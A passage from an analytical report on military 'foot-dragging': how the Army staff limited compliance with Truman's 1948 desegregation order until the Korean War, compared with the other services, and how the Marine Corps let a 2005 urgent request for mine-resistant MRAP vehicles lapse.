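Reid called the Army's answer a rehash of past accomplishments. Kenworthy argued in a point-by-point rebuttal that the Army would never reach the integration it claimed as its ultimate objective as long as its first objective was a fixed number of Black units, segregated at battalion level.

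Johnson rejected the second reply on 7 June, but he was less firm than he looked. He cut a sentence Lanham had drafted for him, which said that the Army's action, however modest at first, must carry an "unmistakable promise of an ultimate solution". He told the Army to consider the committee's recommendations and set a new deadline of 20 June. The parties postponed that date several times, and in the end Gray could submit his program "at his discretion". In Feaver's model, Johnson's office could now detect a hollow reply, but the only penalty it imposed was to make the Army write another.

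On 5 July Gray gave Fahy an outline of a further plan. When his staff sent it forward, the Army's director of personnel had warned that beyond these steps there was "very little major compromise area left short of complete integration". Two disagreements remained because the Army would not assign school-trained Black soldiers to vacancies in white units or give up its limit on Black enlistment. The outline was still a proposal under discussion and changed nothing for soldiers.

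But public pressure was growing. In July, *The New York Times* accused the Army of stalling and of a "private insurrection". The Army staff prepared another reply, and on 29 August the vice chief of staff, General Wade Haislip, wrote privately to Gray that it was almost identical to the July outline and that its new concessions on jobs would only require the Army to convert some units from white to Black.

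Haislip's memo is some of the best evidence in the case, because he wasn't writing for Johnson or the committee. It shows that the staff knew the Army could offer to open more jobs and still keep the races apart. When Gray met Fahy on 16 September, he went further than Haislip had expected and accepted in principle that Black graduates of Army schools could fill vacancies in any unit.

### The third plan

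Gray sent Johnson the new program on 30 September. Gray had asked Fahy beforehand to approve it personally, but Fahy wanted the whole committee to see it. Johnson approved the program and announced it to the press without consulting the committee.

This plan did open all occupational specialties to qualified soldiers, abolish racial quotas in the Army's schools and end separate promotion systems. Black recruits could now apply for the 85 courses that had been closed to them in the spring. But the plan kept the racial quota on enlistment and omitted Gray's concession of 16 September. A Black soldier could train as a radio repairman and still have no unit where he could do that job.

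Johnson had his own reasons to accept it. He had told Congress that his directive and the services' replies made a law against segregation unnecessary, so the dispute had become a political liability. Kenworthy reported that Johnson had tried to have the committee disbanded. MacGregor suggests that Johnson approved the plan quickly to present the committee with an accomplished fact and leave Truman little excuse for prolonging the negotiations. Subordinates can more easily comply only on paper when their superior also wants to announce that his order has succeeded.

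It failed because Johnson himself answered to Truman. Fahy asked the White House to withhold comment until the committee had reviewed the plan. On 6 October Truman called the plan a good progress report that "isn't finished yet", and said his aim was racial integration. The argument then turned to assignments and enlistment.

### Who resisted, and whether it was foot-dragging

*Service Interests Versus Presidential Intent* identifies Royall, a civilian, as the leader of the resistance, so the dispute was not simply between civilians who wanted change and soldiers who didn't. In September 1948 he overruled his staff and ordered plans for an experimental integrated unit, but MacGregor thinks he did it largely to buy time. In December Royall widened the proposal to include the other services, which he thought likely to refuse. They refused, and the experiment did not go ahead.

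Some generals wanted to move faster on integration. In November 1948, Lieutenant General Clarence Huebner, who commanded the Army in Europe, asked to place Black platoons in his cavalry regiments, but the Army staff in Washington refused. General Lanham repeatedly pressed for firmer language than the secretary of defense would sign. When Royall agreed with the staff, a president who relied on the civilian secretary to control the Army was relying on someone who was resisting him.

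The Army's case clearly meets the first of the four conditions for foot-dragging, since both Truman and Johnson had given orders. The Army's leaders did not openly refuse them. Royall argued for segregation in public, but he presented it as a way of meeting Truman's standard. Bradley told instructors at Fort Knox in July 1948 that the Army would keep segregation as long as the country did, but he didn't know about Truman's order when he said it, and he apologized to the president for the confusion.

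It is harder to tell from the first reply than from the second whether the Army understood its orders. Johnson's directive allowed some segregated units, and Royall was convinced that separate treatment could be equal. But the directive also called for a detailed plan, and Reid had told the services not to send back a description of present practice. The Army had little room for misunderstanding by the second reply, because Johnson had rejected one defense of Circular 124 and asked for specific actions. A clearer order should have corrected any misreading, but the Army sent another defense of the circular, which was mostly a better-argued refusal to change.

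The last condition is whether the Army could have done more, or done it sooner. It could not have integrated every unit at once, and the committee never demanded that, but it could have opened the schools and job lists sooner. When it agreed to open them in September, its soldiers' test scores were not much better than in April, and neither the draft law nor the other services' entry standards had removed its larger share of low-scoring recruits. Pressure probably explains the change better than new leadership. Although a new chief of staff arrived in August, Gray, the new secretary, signed both the reply of 26 May, which defended the closed jobs, and the plan of 30 September, which opened them. In between came a second rejection, a summer of negotiation with Fahy and a good deal of bad press.

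## Obeying in words while keeping the limits that matter: assignments and quotas, 1949 to 1954

Gray's program of 30 September 1949 opened every Army job and school to Black soldiers but kept two limits. Black soldiers could still serve only in Black units or in certain places in overhead units, and could make up only about 10% of the Army.

Under the first limit, a Black soldier could qualify for a job and still have no place to do it. Suppose a Black truck driver scored well enough in 1949 to train as a telephone repeaterman, a job in which the Army was short of men. The September plan let him take the course and qualify. But he couldn't join a white signal unit that needed a repeaterman, and the Army had only four places for Black repeatermen. Unless one of those fell vacant, he would go back to his old company and drive a truck. The Army could truthfully report that it had trained him.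 It could also complain that the course had been a waste, which was its original argument for keeping Black soldiers out of the schools.

The quota kept other qualified men from joining. *The Fahy Committee Versus the Department of Defense* reports that no Black student who finished high school in June 1949 could enlist, however good his grades, because the Army had filled the quota months earlier. The committee complained that many of the places went to low-scoring soldiers who kept reenlisting. The quota also made segregation manageable, because the Army could fit its Black soldiers into a limited number of Black units only if it controlled how many joined.

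### The two messages of October 1949

In a message of 1 October, the Adjutant General sent commanders Gray's plan as "additional policies" to follow until the Army revised Circular 124. The message didn't clearly rule out placing Black specialists in white units, so some commanders began to do so.

The Army staff's personnel division and its organization and training division stopped them on 27 October with the second message. It let commanders keep assigning Black soldiers to Black units and to "Negro spaces" in overhead units. Kenworthy called this a step backward, because even the old policy had not reserved places by race in overhead units.

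Kenworthy never locked his Pentagon office or his desk drawer. He knew that Black soldiers and civilians worked in the message centers, and he expected one of them to tip him off if the staff tried anything underhand. A few days after the second message went out, he found a copy in the drawer. He had kept the committee's dealings with the Army private until then, but he took both messages to an old friend who edited *The Washington Post*'s editorial page. This account is Kenworthy's own, written in 1976.

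Newspapers soon ran headlines saying that senior officers were evading Gray. The *Post* argued that the second message undid even the plan's limited improvements, and called on Gray to assert himself. Gray, who had learned of the message from the newspapers, was furious. He canceled it and announced on 3 November that some qualified Black specialists would join white units. But two weeks later he told Fahy that he was simply continuing the plan of 30 September, and he would not admit that the episode had shown how easily his staff could evade the plan.

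This episode is a good test for foot-dragging because the commanders and the staff were working from the same plan. Some commanders had begun placing Black specialists in white units within four weeks, so the Army could have done more. It is less certain that the staff understood what Gray wanted. His plan left out his September promise to Fahy on assignments, so an officer who read only the plan could have taken the narrow view in good faith. But the personnel director's warning in June shows that his division knew what was at stake. The *Pittsburgh Courier*, a Black newspaper, claimed the Army had made a colonel the scapegoat for more senior officials. MacGregor's notes give this some support, since they cite a memorandum on the subject from the personnel directorate to the Adjutant General two days before the message.

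### How the committee won on assignments

By then the Army needed the White House's approval as well as Johnson's. On 11 October Fahy had suggested three options to Truman: Johnson could issue a further statement on assignments, the committee could publish its recommendations, or the talks could resume. Truman told his military aide to take the matter up with Johnson, who withdrew from the dispute. David Niles, the White House adviser on racial matters, then told the Army to submit any new circular to the White House before publishing it, and said approval would depend on the committee's opinion.

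The staff could still hope to outlast the committee. Late in October Kenworthy warned its members that the obstructionists in the personnel division wanted the committee to submit its final recommendations, whatever they were, and disband, but the committee continued its work.

The draft circular that the Army sent on 25 November let Black "specialists" serve in white units, but it preserved the limit, largely because the Army defined that word narrowly. Kenworthy explained to the committee that the Army used it for men recruited for critically needed jobs. The draft therefore excluded most soldiers who had learned a specialty at an Army school, and the truck driver who had trained as a repeaterman would have stayed in his driving job.

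On 9 December Kenworthy telephoned Philleo Nash at the White House and read him a press statement that Fahy had drafted. As Fahy expected, the White House wanted no publicity. Nash instead asked the committee to explain in writing what the president's order required, and predicted that the White House would make the Army comply. The committee sent its comments on 14 December.

On 27 December, Fahy met Gray and General J. Lawton Collins, the new chief of staff. He described one qualified soldier who could not have a job because of his color, and asked them to try the committee's approach. Gray objected that "this would mean the complete end of segregation", but agreed to try it. In return, Fahy accepted looser wording, because Collins expected mandatory language to cause administrative trouble.

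MacGregor thinks White House pressure played a major role and that Fahy also persuaded the two men. Davenport probably helped too. Gray had sent for Davenport, who told him that the staff officers advising him had deceived him. Kenworthy later called this conversation decisive.

The Army issued the new regulation on 16 January 1950. It required commanders to use Black soldiers according to their skills and to assign them to any unit "without regard to race or color". The Army also published a list of 40 specialties in which it was short of men and told commanders to fill those vacancies on the same basis. The regulation included no process for checking whether they did.

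### The terms on which the Army gave up the quota

The committee wanted to replace the racial quota with limits based on test scores. Anyone scoring 90 or more could enlist, men scoring 80 to 89 could make up at most 13.4% of the Army, and almost nobody scoring below 80 could join. The committee calculated that an Army of 611,400 would then have 65,565 Black soldiers, or 10.7%.

The Army staff expected many more. About 11,000 Black men turned 18 each month, and the staff estimated from this that Black recruits would make up 15 to 20% of the monthly intake with a minimum score of 90, or 19 to 31% with a minimum of 80. The committee replied that the staff had forgotten to subtract men who were unfit or still in school. After subtracting them, the committee estimated 5% with a minimum of 90 and 10.6% with a minimum of 80.

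The staff also pointed to the Air Force, where 16.4% of recruits were Black in the third quarter of 1949, after it had dropped its quota. But the Army's quota had helped produce that figure. *Integration in the Air Force and the Navy*, another chapter of MacGregor's history, reports that many of those Black recruits had turned to the Air Force because the Army's quota was full.

Gray took the dispute to Truman. On 1 March 1950 he offered to drop the quota, provided he could go back to controlling enlistment by race if a fair trial produced "a disproportionate balance of racial strengths". The condition, as MacGregor quotes it, set no percentage. Truman agreed, and the Army opened recruiting to everyone in April without a public announcement.

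On paper, the Army had now given up both limits. Truman discharged the committee on 6 July, shortly after the Korean War began. Its members had wanted a watchdog to succeed it, but Niles persuaded them to leave this out of their final report because it would imply that the services would keep their promises only if policed. By July the Army had added only seven specialties to the list of 40. It had also disbanded the staff office that monitored the new policy and reassigned its two members. Kenworthy concluded that the Army meant "to do as little as possible" to carry out the policy. Davenport later thought this too gloomy, because the Army soon began to integrate its training centers and send more Black recruits into combat jobs, which made the list less important.

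According to *The Army Integrates*, MacGregor's chapter on the following years, Collins wanted more integration than most of his staff did, but he also wanted the change to be orderly. In February 1950 a board of senior officers, which had consulted more than 60 Army officials and about 280 officers and men, advised keeping the Black units and the 10% quota. Gray and Collins did not answer the report, but they did little to change the Army's practices. In April 1951, nearly three years after Truman's order, 98% of the Army's Black soldiers still served in segregated units.

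### Korea

The war brought in more Black soldiers than the segregated units could hold. The Army doubled in size in five months. Black men made up 8.2% of first-time recruits in March 1950, just before the quota ended, and 25.2% in August. So the staff's forecast of enlistments was closer than the committee's, though the Army was by then accepting men with scores as low as 70. By April 1951 some Black units were 60% over their authorized strength, while white units in Korea were running short of men.

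The staff in Washington tried to find places for the extra soldiers without mixing units. Major General Anthony McAuliffe, the chief of personnel, asked for more Black units. The operations staff objected that the Army had no budget for them and proposed shipping the surplus soldiers overseas as replacements, so commanders there had to decide where to put them.

Some of those commanders had already begun to mix their units. In August 1950 the 9th Infantry Regiment received two Black officers and 89 Black enlisted men as replacements, and its commander put them into two badly depleted white battalions. In September another 60 men from the regiment's Black battalion joined them, and the officers and men involved agreed to the move. The regiment then assigned 225 Black replacements wherever it needed them. By May 1951, 61% of infantry companies in the Eighth Army, the main American force in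 Korea, were at least partly integrated. But about 81% of the Black soldiers in the theater still served in segregated units that spring, because most of the mixed companies had only a few Black members.

Training camps in the United States faced a similar problem. Draft boards decided who arrived on each train, so a camp could have idle instructors in a white unit and overworked ones in a Black unit. Fort Ord in California began training Black and white recruits together, and by March 1951 all nine training divisions had followed. They reported no racial incidents. The commander at Fort Jackson in South Carolina called it "ridiculous" to sort arriving recruits by race.

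The January 1950 regulation had directed commanders to assign trained Black soldiers to any unit, and once commanders needed men, some did so within weeks. This is strong evidence that the Army had been dragging its feet in the first half of 1950. The war had made white units more willing to take anyone who could fight, so the change might have gone less smoothly in peacetime. But if the Army expected serious trouble, it could have tested the change in a few units.

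The record of the 24th Infantry, a Black regiment, gave commanders another reason to end segregation. In September 1950 its division commander called it "untrustworthy", asked to have it removed from combat, and recommended spreading its men through other units. A later investigation found that 62% of the regiment's men were in the two lowest test categories, compared with 41% and 46% in the division's white regiments. The Army had also not given the regiment the extra officers that its own policy recommended for such units. Thurgood Marshall, then a lawyer for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, went to the Far East to investigate the courts-martial of Black soldiers. He concluded that the men could not have had fair trials and blamed segregation.

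General Matthew Ridgway, who took over the Far East command in April 1951, had seen the regiment's problems for himself. On 14 May he asked for permission to end segregation throughout his command, and the Army approved his plan on 1 July.

### The Army's research on mixed units

The Army started two studies in the spring of 1951. For one, a team from the personnel staff went to Korea and concentrated on combat commanders' views. The other, code-named Project CLEAR, came from the Operations Research Office, a contract agency run by Johns Hopkins University. *Utilization of Negro Manpower in the Army*, a journal article about the project, describes it as partly quantitative. The researchers used test scores, comparisons of Black and white soldiers' combat performance, and evidence about how the two groups got along, including opinions, incidents and behavior. The staff of a polling firm, International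 Public Opinion Research, did much of the fieldwork. Bogart (1969) published two of their field reports in *Social research and the desegregation of the U. S. Army*.

According to the results summarized in *The Army Integrates*, large Black units were on average less reliable than large white ones, and small Black units varied widely. But Black soldiers in mixed units performed about as well as the white soldiers beside them. Integration raised Black soldiers' morale without lowering white soldiers'. Almost all Black soldiers supported integration, while white soldiers, whatever they thought privately, showed no open hostility and generally became more favorable to it with experience. White officers in charge of Black units tended to attribute their problems to race, while officers in mixed units treated theirs as ordinary military problems.

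The researchers could not randomly assign soldiers to mixed and segregated units. The commanders who integrated first may have been the most willing to make it work, and the Black soldiers they took may have been better than average. But the findings closely matched the Army's surveys of the mixed companies of 1945, and the training camps, which had little control over who arrived, had also integrated without incident.

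The researchers also recommended limits. In their final report, they considered 15 Black soldiers to 85 white ones the best ratio for mixed units. Most commanders with experience of integration wanted no more than two Black soldiers in a squad. These figures did not show whether the Army needed a racial limit.

Collins heard the CLEAR findings on 23 July, three weeks after the Army had approved Ridgway's plan to integrate in Korea, so the studies did not cause that decision. MacGregor thinks they mattered more afterward, when they helped persuade traditionalists that integration should extend to the rest of the Army.

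### From Korea to the rest of the Army

Ridgway dissolved the 24th Infantry on 1 October 1951 and moved its men to other units. By the end of that month the Eighth Army had integrated about 75% of its infantry units, and in May 1952 it finished the rest. On 29 December 1951 Collins ordered all major commanders to prepare integration programs. (*The Army Integrates* also dates his worldwide order to December 1952, but Europe had begun its program by April of that year.)

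Commanders in Europe were skeptical of integration, and most had not heard how it was going in Korea. Their chief, General Thomas Handy, submitted a plan that would have kept segregated service units and screened Black officers and sergeants for combat duty. Collins removed both provisions but gave Handy more time to integrate the service units. If Collins had simply accepted Handy's promise to integrate, Handy could have kept the limits, as Gray's staff had tried to do in 1949.

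In the United States, some commanders moved faster than official policy allowed. In September 1951, the Sixth Army's commander told Washington that integration there had gone further than the staff might realize. McAuliffe agreed but replied that "my superiors are not prepared to admit that we are already launched" on an integration program. The Army's practice had changed before its documents did, which is the reverse of paper compliance.

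By October 1953, 95% of the Army's Black soldiers were in integrated units. The Army closed its last major Black unit, the 94th Engineer Battalion in Europe, in November 1954. It still capped the Black share of individual units, at 12% in combat units and higher in others. These caps did much less harm than the old quota because they didn't stop Black men from joining the Army or keep them in Black units, but MacGregor calls them a residual form of discrimination.

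### The same order in the other services

The Air Force integrated much faster. The table's Air Force percentages up to May 1950 come from monthly counts in *Integration in the Air Force and the Navy*, in which a unit counts as Black only if more than half its members were Black.

| Date | Black airmen in integrated units | Black soldiers in integrated units |
|---|---|---|
| July 1949 | 34% | – |
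| December 1949 | 71% | – |
| May 1950 | 82% | – |
| End of 1950 | 95% | – |
| April 1951 | – | 2% |
| October 1953 | – | 95% |

The Air Force removed most of the limits on integration from its May 1949 order before issuing it. Early drafts let commanders segregate barracks "if considered necessary", capped the Black share of formerly white units at 10%, and let commanders keep Black airmen in Black units if they were "key personnel" or "best suited" to them. Any of these clauses could have let a reluctant commander keep most of his old arrangements. Eugene Zuckert, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, deleted the cap and the exceptions. His office probably also removed the barracks clause, about which he said, "I wouldn't want to give the commanders that kind of sweeping power."

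Senior officers also made commanders personally responsible for the change and checked their progress monthly. General Laurence Kuter warned his subordinates that commanders who could not cope with integration "will have no place in the Air Force structure". The original plan had kept some Black service units, but these lost so many men to other units that the Air Force closed nearly all of them.

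This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Army. The Air Force was only about 6% Black, set higher entry standards and lacked the resources to run separate flying units for a small number of Black pilots. Those differences could explain why the Air Force finished first, but not why the Army's staff ordered commanders to stop placing qualified men in vacant jobs.

The Navy's written policy was much better than the Army's, but Black sailors' jobs changed slowly. The Navy had adopted a policy of integration in 1946 and had no racial quota. In 1949, 62% of its Black sailors still worked in the Steward's Branch, which had only nonwhite members, and it had just 19 Black officers. After Johnson rejected the Navy's first reply to his directive, it sent Black officers to recruit at schools and agreed to give chief stewards the status of chief petty officers. The Defense Department's *military integration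 timeline* records that Black sailors became a minority in the Steward's Branch only in February 1952.

The Marine Corps used the same method as the Army. In November 1949 it announced that Black marines could fill vacancies "in any unit where their services can be effectively utilized", but it kept its Black units and allowed for new ones. On the same day, the commandant, General Clifton Cates, told a senior commander to give the support establishment priority when assigning individual Black marines and to assign Black officers only to Black units, according to *Integration of the Marine Corps*. White marines could serve in a new Black unit only while its members were training.

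The Corps abandoned this system in Korea for much the same reasons as the Army. Combat units needed men, and the number of Black marines rose from about 1,500 in 1949 to about 17,000 in late 1953. One regiment received a Black service unit of 54 men and immediately split it among its combat battalions. The Corps adopted a general policy of integration in December 1951.

The Marine Corps then kept a narrower limit on assignments. Headquarters could refuse to give a Black sergeant a particular post for any reason "of overriding interest to the Marine Corps", and commanders regularly asked it not to send them Black sergeants. The Corps later justified such exclusions as being for the marine's own welfare, and did not drop most of them until 1962.

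### The order, the committee and the war

Truman's order was less decisive in the other services than in the Army. The Navy's policy predated the order, and the Air Force had begun discussing integration in 1947. For the Army, the order mattered mainly because it created a committee that would not approve a plan until the Army gave up the two limits. MacGregor's closing chapter, *Conclusion*, credits the committee with turning the order into a working program, but gives the shortage of men in Korea as the immediate reason for integration there.

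The Korean War cannot be the whole explanation, because the Army had fought the Second World War with segregated units, apart from a few experiments. It could add Black units then as more Black men joined. By 1951 it no longer had a quota to limit Black enlistment, and it lacked the money to absorb the increase by adding units. Officers in the field could also appeal to the January 1950 regulation, and the Far East command's inspector general urged his colleagues to observe its "spirit". The committee deserves some credit for what commanders did in Korea, because it had won both the new regulation and the end of the quota.

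The Marine Corps is the best evidence against giving the committee too much credit. The committee had changed little there, and the Corps had no 10% quota to abolish, yet the Marines integrated in Korea at about the same time as the Army. But the Marines had far fewer Black units to dissolve. Without the committee's work, the Army might have restored its quota when Black enlistment rose in 1950, since Gray's agreement with Truman still allowed this and the staff wanted to do it. By the spring of 1951, however, the secretary of defense had ordered the services to share low-scoring recruits more evenly, which removed the Army's best excuse for its own quota.

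## Letting an urgent request lapse: mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

On 17 February 2005 Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, the deputy commander of the Marines in western Iraq, signed an urgent request for 1,169 armored trucks designed to survive mines and roadside bombs. The Marine Corps neither approved nor rejected it. Staff worked on the request for a few months and then stopped, and a computer specialist closed the file in November 2006.

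Unlike the Army staff in 1949, the Marine staff had no civilian directive to carry out. The request for these trucks came from a field commander to his own service, and no civilian order backed it until May 2007, when Secretary of Defense Robert Gates made the trucks the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. Letting the request lapse was therefore not foot-dragging as defined here. The report includes the case because it is unusually well documented and a staff could treat a civilian's order the same way. The case combines two of the six forms, the lapsed request and the lesser substitute.

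### Why the shape of the hull mattered

The military calls these trucks mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs. A bomb under a vehicle can injure the crew with flying fragments, with a pressure wave that damages the lungs and ears, or by throwing the vehicle upward so hard that the seat breaks their bones. An MRAP's armored hull is V-shaped underneath, so it deflects much of the blast to the sides, whereas a flat floor takes the blast directly.

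Raising a vehicle higher off the ground also reduces the blast it takes. Representative Duncan Hunter of the House Armed Services Committee said that a vehicle one foot off the ground takes 16 times the blast of one four feet off it. His figure assumes that the force falls with the square of the distance (4 × 4 = 16).

The Marines in Iraq mostly drove Humvees, light trucks with a flat bottom, little ground clearance and an aluminum body. A factory-armored version, the M1114, gave better protection against roadside bombs but kept the flat bottom. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), a Marine in an MRAP was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than one in an armored Humvee.

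Both the threat from mines and the vehicles to counter it were known before 2005. Rhodesia and South Africa had developed mine-resistant vehicles decades earlier. Mines caused 60% of American vehicle losses in Somalia in the 1990s, and a 1994 after-action report called the Humvee a death trap if an antitank mine went off under it, even with a protection kit. The report recommended mine-resistant vehicles for unsecured roads, and both the Army and the Marine Corps received copies. In Iraq, homemade bombs were causing about half of American combat deaths by December 2003 (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform*, 2009).

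### The route from a commander to a purchase

The Marine Corps had a special procedure for equipment that troops in combat needed urgently. A request was supposed to pass through these steps:

1. The commander in the field describes what he needs and sends the request through his higher headquarters, in this case Marine Corps Forces Pacific.
2. The Combat Development Command in Quantico, Virginia, gives it to a working group, which recommends a course of action.
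3. A council of senior Marine leaders, chaired by the assistant commandant, approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. Budget officials find the money, usually from other programs or from extra war funds voted by Congress.
5. The Combat Development Command writes a formal requirement, and the Marine Corps Systems Command buys the equipment.

The council couldn't decide on a request until the working group made a recommendation, so the group could block a request by not finishing its work.

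The procedure could be fairly quick. In December 2003 the Marines asked for 27 blast-protected vehicles, also a type of MRAP, for their engineers. The council approved the request in January 2004, and the first vehicle reached the troops that October.

### How the request stopped

Hejlik's request reached Quantico on 22 February 2005. He asked for 759 general combat vehicles, 229 troop carriers, 65 vehicles for bomb disposal and engineering, 58 cargo trucks and 58 ambulances. He wrote that the Marines could not go on taking "serious and grave casualties" when companies already sold a solution, according to CBS News' *Probe Blames Marines For Faulty Vehicles*.

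At first, officials took the request seriously. The Systems Command had seen a draft in November 2004, had found nine possible suppliers, and planned to begin deliveries by March 2006. On 29 March 2005 a group of officers proposed MRAPs to a safety board of senior generals. The assistant commandant, General William Nyland, favored the idea and told Lieutenant General James Mattis, head of the Combat Development Command, to study whether a mine-resistant vehicle could replace the Humvee and to report at the board's next meeting. The inspector general's auditors later found no evidence that anyone had done the study.

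Meanwhile, the working group discussed the trucks' cost, reliability and upkeep, and whether they suited a force that had to deploy quickly overseas. At the end of March, the group sent Mattis a paper. Members kept three versions and couldn't remember which one they had sent, but the latest version recommended buying a limited number of MRAPs immediately. Mattis told the auditors that he had ordered work to continue and didn't know why the group never produced a course of action.

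The substitute came in June, when the Corps' commandant, General Michael Hagee, decided to replace every Humvee in the war zone with an M1114. The Corps had just received $216.8 million for M1114s, but it needed 1,809 of them, which would cost about $415 million. Lieutenant General Richard Kelly, who ran installations and logistics, emailed other generals that the M1114 was the best protection available. Lieutenant General Wallace Gregson, who commanded Marine Corps Forces Pacific, replied to everyone that the Corps needed more than M1114s. He told the auditors he never learned what happened to his recommendation.

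Hagee had good reasons for his choice. A factory was already producing M1114s, and most attacks at the time came from the side of the road. Civilian leaders also wanted armored Humvees. In December 2004 a soldier had complained publicly to Donald Rumsfeld, Gates's predecessor, about makeshift armor, and within a week Rumsfeld had made armored Humvees and armor kits a priority. But the M1114 gave little protection against bombs buried in the road. By the summer of 2006 insurgents were burying more bombs, partly because the armored Humvees had made attacks from the roadside less effective.

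Hagee told the auditors that he hadn't meant to rule out MRAPs or to stop work on the request. The auditors found no record that anyone else had decided to stop it. The working group reported on the request to the council three times. In March 2005 it said the request was proceeding with "no issues", in June that there were some issues, and on 8 August that there were again none. In August it also said that the Systems Command was developing a solution. But the Systems Command was waiting for an approved requirement, which it couldn't get until the working group made a recommendation.

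The Combat Development Command could not produce any record of further work on the request after that meeting. Some of its officials believed that Marine Corps Forces Pacific had downgraded the request to non-urgent, but Marine Corps Forces Pacific had no record of doing so and doubted that it had the authority.

Hejlik's unit also left Iraq soon after he signed the request, and another Marine force replaced it. The new commanders had not written the request, so they had less reason to ask what had happened to it.

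### What the auditors found

Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser at Marine Corps headquarters, prompted the audit. In a study of the case, he accused the Corps of mismanagement that had led to deaths. The study leaked to the Associated Press in February 2008, and the Corps then asked for an outside investigation. A spokesman told DVIDS, a military news service, that the allegations were serious enough to need an independent third party.

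The inspector general concluded in December 2008 that the Combat Development Command had not followed the Marine Corps's own procedure. As a result, the council never got to decide whether to buy MRAPs. The auditors also thought the command should have asked the Marines in Iraq to resubmit the request through a joint procedure created in July 2005. That procedure would have sent the request to the Joint Staff and to an office under the secretary of defense, where officials outside the Marine Corps could have tracked its progress.

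The auditors wrote that Hagee's decision had "apparently" deterred the staff from finishing its work. They found no criminal negligence and did not conclude that anyone had deliberately suppressed the request. They also did not estimate how many Marines might have lived if the Corps had acted on it.

Hejlik's original request is probably better evidence of what he wanted in 2005 than his later statements, which favored the Corps. In July 2007 he wrote that buying M1114s had been the right decision in 2005, and he later told the auditors that he had expected MRAPs within two to five years. The auditors pointed out that his request gave the vehicles first priority and called the need urgent. Hejlik was still a serving general when he reinterpreted it, and the Corps was under public attack over the matter.

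Many other urgent requests also fared badly. The Marines submitted 113 between January 2005 and August 2006. The Naval Audit Service examined 29 of them and called the process "not effective", Inside Defense (2007) reported. On average, a request took 74 days to reach Quantico and another 105 days to get through the Combat Development Command's review. Only seven of the 29 had led to equipment being fielded.

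Len Blaisol, an official who helped run the process, disputed this. He argued that some requests were for things the Corps was already buying, others were for things nobody could supply, and sometimes a different item met the need. The low number of deliveries is therefore weak evidence of neglect. But the troops didn't always agree that the substitute met their need. According to a briefing by Marine technology staff back from Iraq, described in POGO's *LEAKED DOCUMENT*, the Pentagon and the Corps had fulfilled fewer than 10% of the more than 130 urgent requests made in a year. *Urgent Needs Needed Urgently* (2007) adds that some of the unfulfilled requests had led to solutions the troops hadn't asked for.

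These figures weaken the idea that the staff singled out MRAPs for resistance, since it was slow with other requests as well.

### Gates makes the vehicles a priority

The Marines in Iraq tried again in 2006, this time through the joint procedure. They asked for 185 MRAPs in May and 1,000 more in July. The Pentagon's joint requirements council approved the 1,185 vehicles, and the first contracts followed in November. In January 2007 the Systems Command signed contracts with nine manufacturers to increase production.

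Approval did not bring enough money. On 13 March 2007 General Robert Magnus, by then the Marines' assistant commandant, told the House Armed Services Committee that MRAPs might cut casualties by as much as two-thirds. Yet he and General Richard Cody of the Army described the vehicles as "unfunded requirements", which meant that Congress would have to pay for them on top of the services' budgets. Cody said the Army had a valid requirement for only 335 when it prepared its latest request for war funds. Representative Gene Taylor complained that the Army seemed to be "dragging their feet".

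On 2 May 2007 Gates declared MRAPs the Defense Department's top acquisition priority. He also set up a task force to speed up their production and delivery, and did the same for surveillance drones the next year. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* quotes him on the risk of buying too many: "I don't care what we have left over at the end."

The joint council soon approved far larger numbers. Some of the vehicles went to the Army, the Navy and other users, so the totals in the table can't be compared directly with Hejlik's request. The final figure comes from Dikici (2014), *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicle (MRAP) Program*.

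| Date | MRAPs | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | 1,169 | Requested by the Marines in Iraq |
| May and July 2006 | 1,185 | Requested through the joint procedure |
| After May 2007 | 7,774, then 15,374 | Approved by the joint council |
| July 2008 | 15,838 | Approved by the joint council |
| November 2008 | 12,073 | Shipped to the war zones |
| End of the program | 27,740 | Fielded |

Gates's order was only one reason the pace changed. The first contracts came before it, and Army engineers had already obtained and tested a few MRAPs for clearing mines, so the Pentagon had designs to work from. Congress was also eager to pay. The Pentagon spent $45 billion on MRAPs in about five years, according to USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. With so much extra money, the services had less reason to fear that the trucks would displace their other programs.

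The services still had objections. Army planners had argued that insurgents would answer more armor with bigger bombs. Lamb and colleagues reply that bigger bombs take longer to make and bury, which gives troops a better chance of catching the people who plant them. Several months after Gates's decision, Pentagon officials told Congress that the MRAPs would eventually go into storage, because the service chiefs thought them too heavy for expeditionary missions. The chiefs were disagreeing openly about what to do with the trucks later, and the services still got more than 10,000 of them into the field in about a year and a half.

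### Three explanations for the lapse

Gayl blamed competition for money. In his *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study* (2008), he argues that officials throughout the development system saw MRAPs as a threat to the vehicles they were already planning. They wanted light vehicles that would fit the Corps's future aircraft and its supply ships, and MRAPs were too large and heavy.

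Gayl had documents and emails to work from, but his superiors' instructions kept him from interviewing anyone in the development system, so he had to infer people's motives. He was also involved in the dispute, having advised the Marine command in Iraq in 2006. The leaked briefing on urgent requests supports his charge with a page headed "MNF-W needs competed against funded programs" (MNF-W was the Marine-led command in western Iraq), but this support may not be independent, because the briefing may be partly his own work. His list of documents includes a canceled briefing from the same month, to the same Pentagon office, by the science adviser at Marine headquarters, which was his job.

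His point about who handled the request is more persuasive. The Combat Development Command put the installations and logistics department in charge of assessing it, and that department's chief then got the job of buying M1114s. The office that represented ground combat troops, which had recommended buying the MRAPs, had only a supporting role. Under this division of work, the request could stall even if nobody meant to protect a rival program.

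Lamb and colleagues put more of the blame on the way the military decides what its forces need. They point out that the Pentagon bought the mine-resistant trucks (MRAPs) quickly once senior leaders had approved the requirement and found the money. They think approval was slow because the services prefer to prepare for conventional wars and hope that fights against insurgents will be short. The Army had developed armored Humvees for Somalia, let the program run down, and revived it for Bosnia. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, only 2% of the Army's 110,000 Humvees had armor. Pentagon experts were also recommending MRAPs to the Iraqi army while requirements officials thought them a poor fit for American troops.

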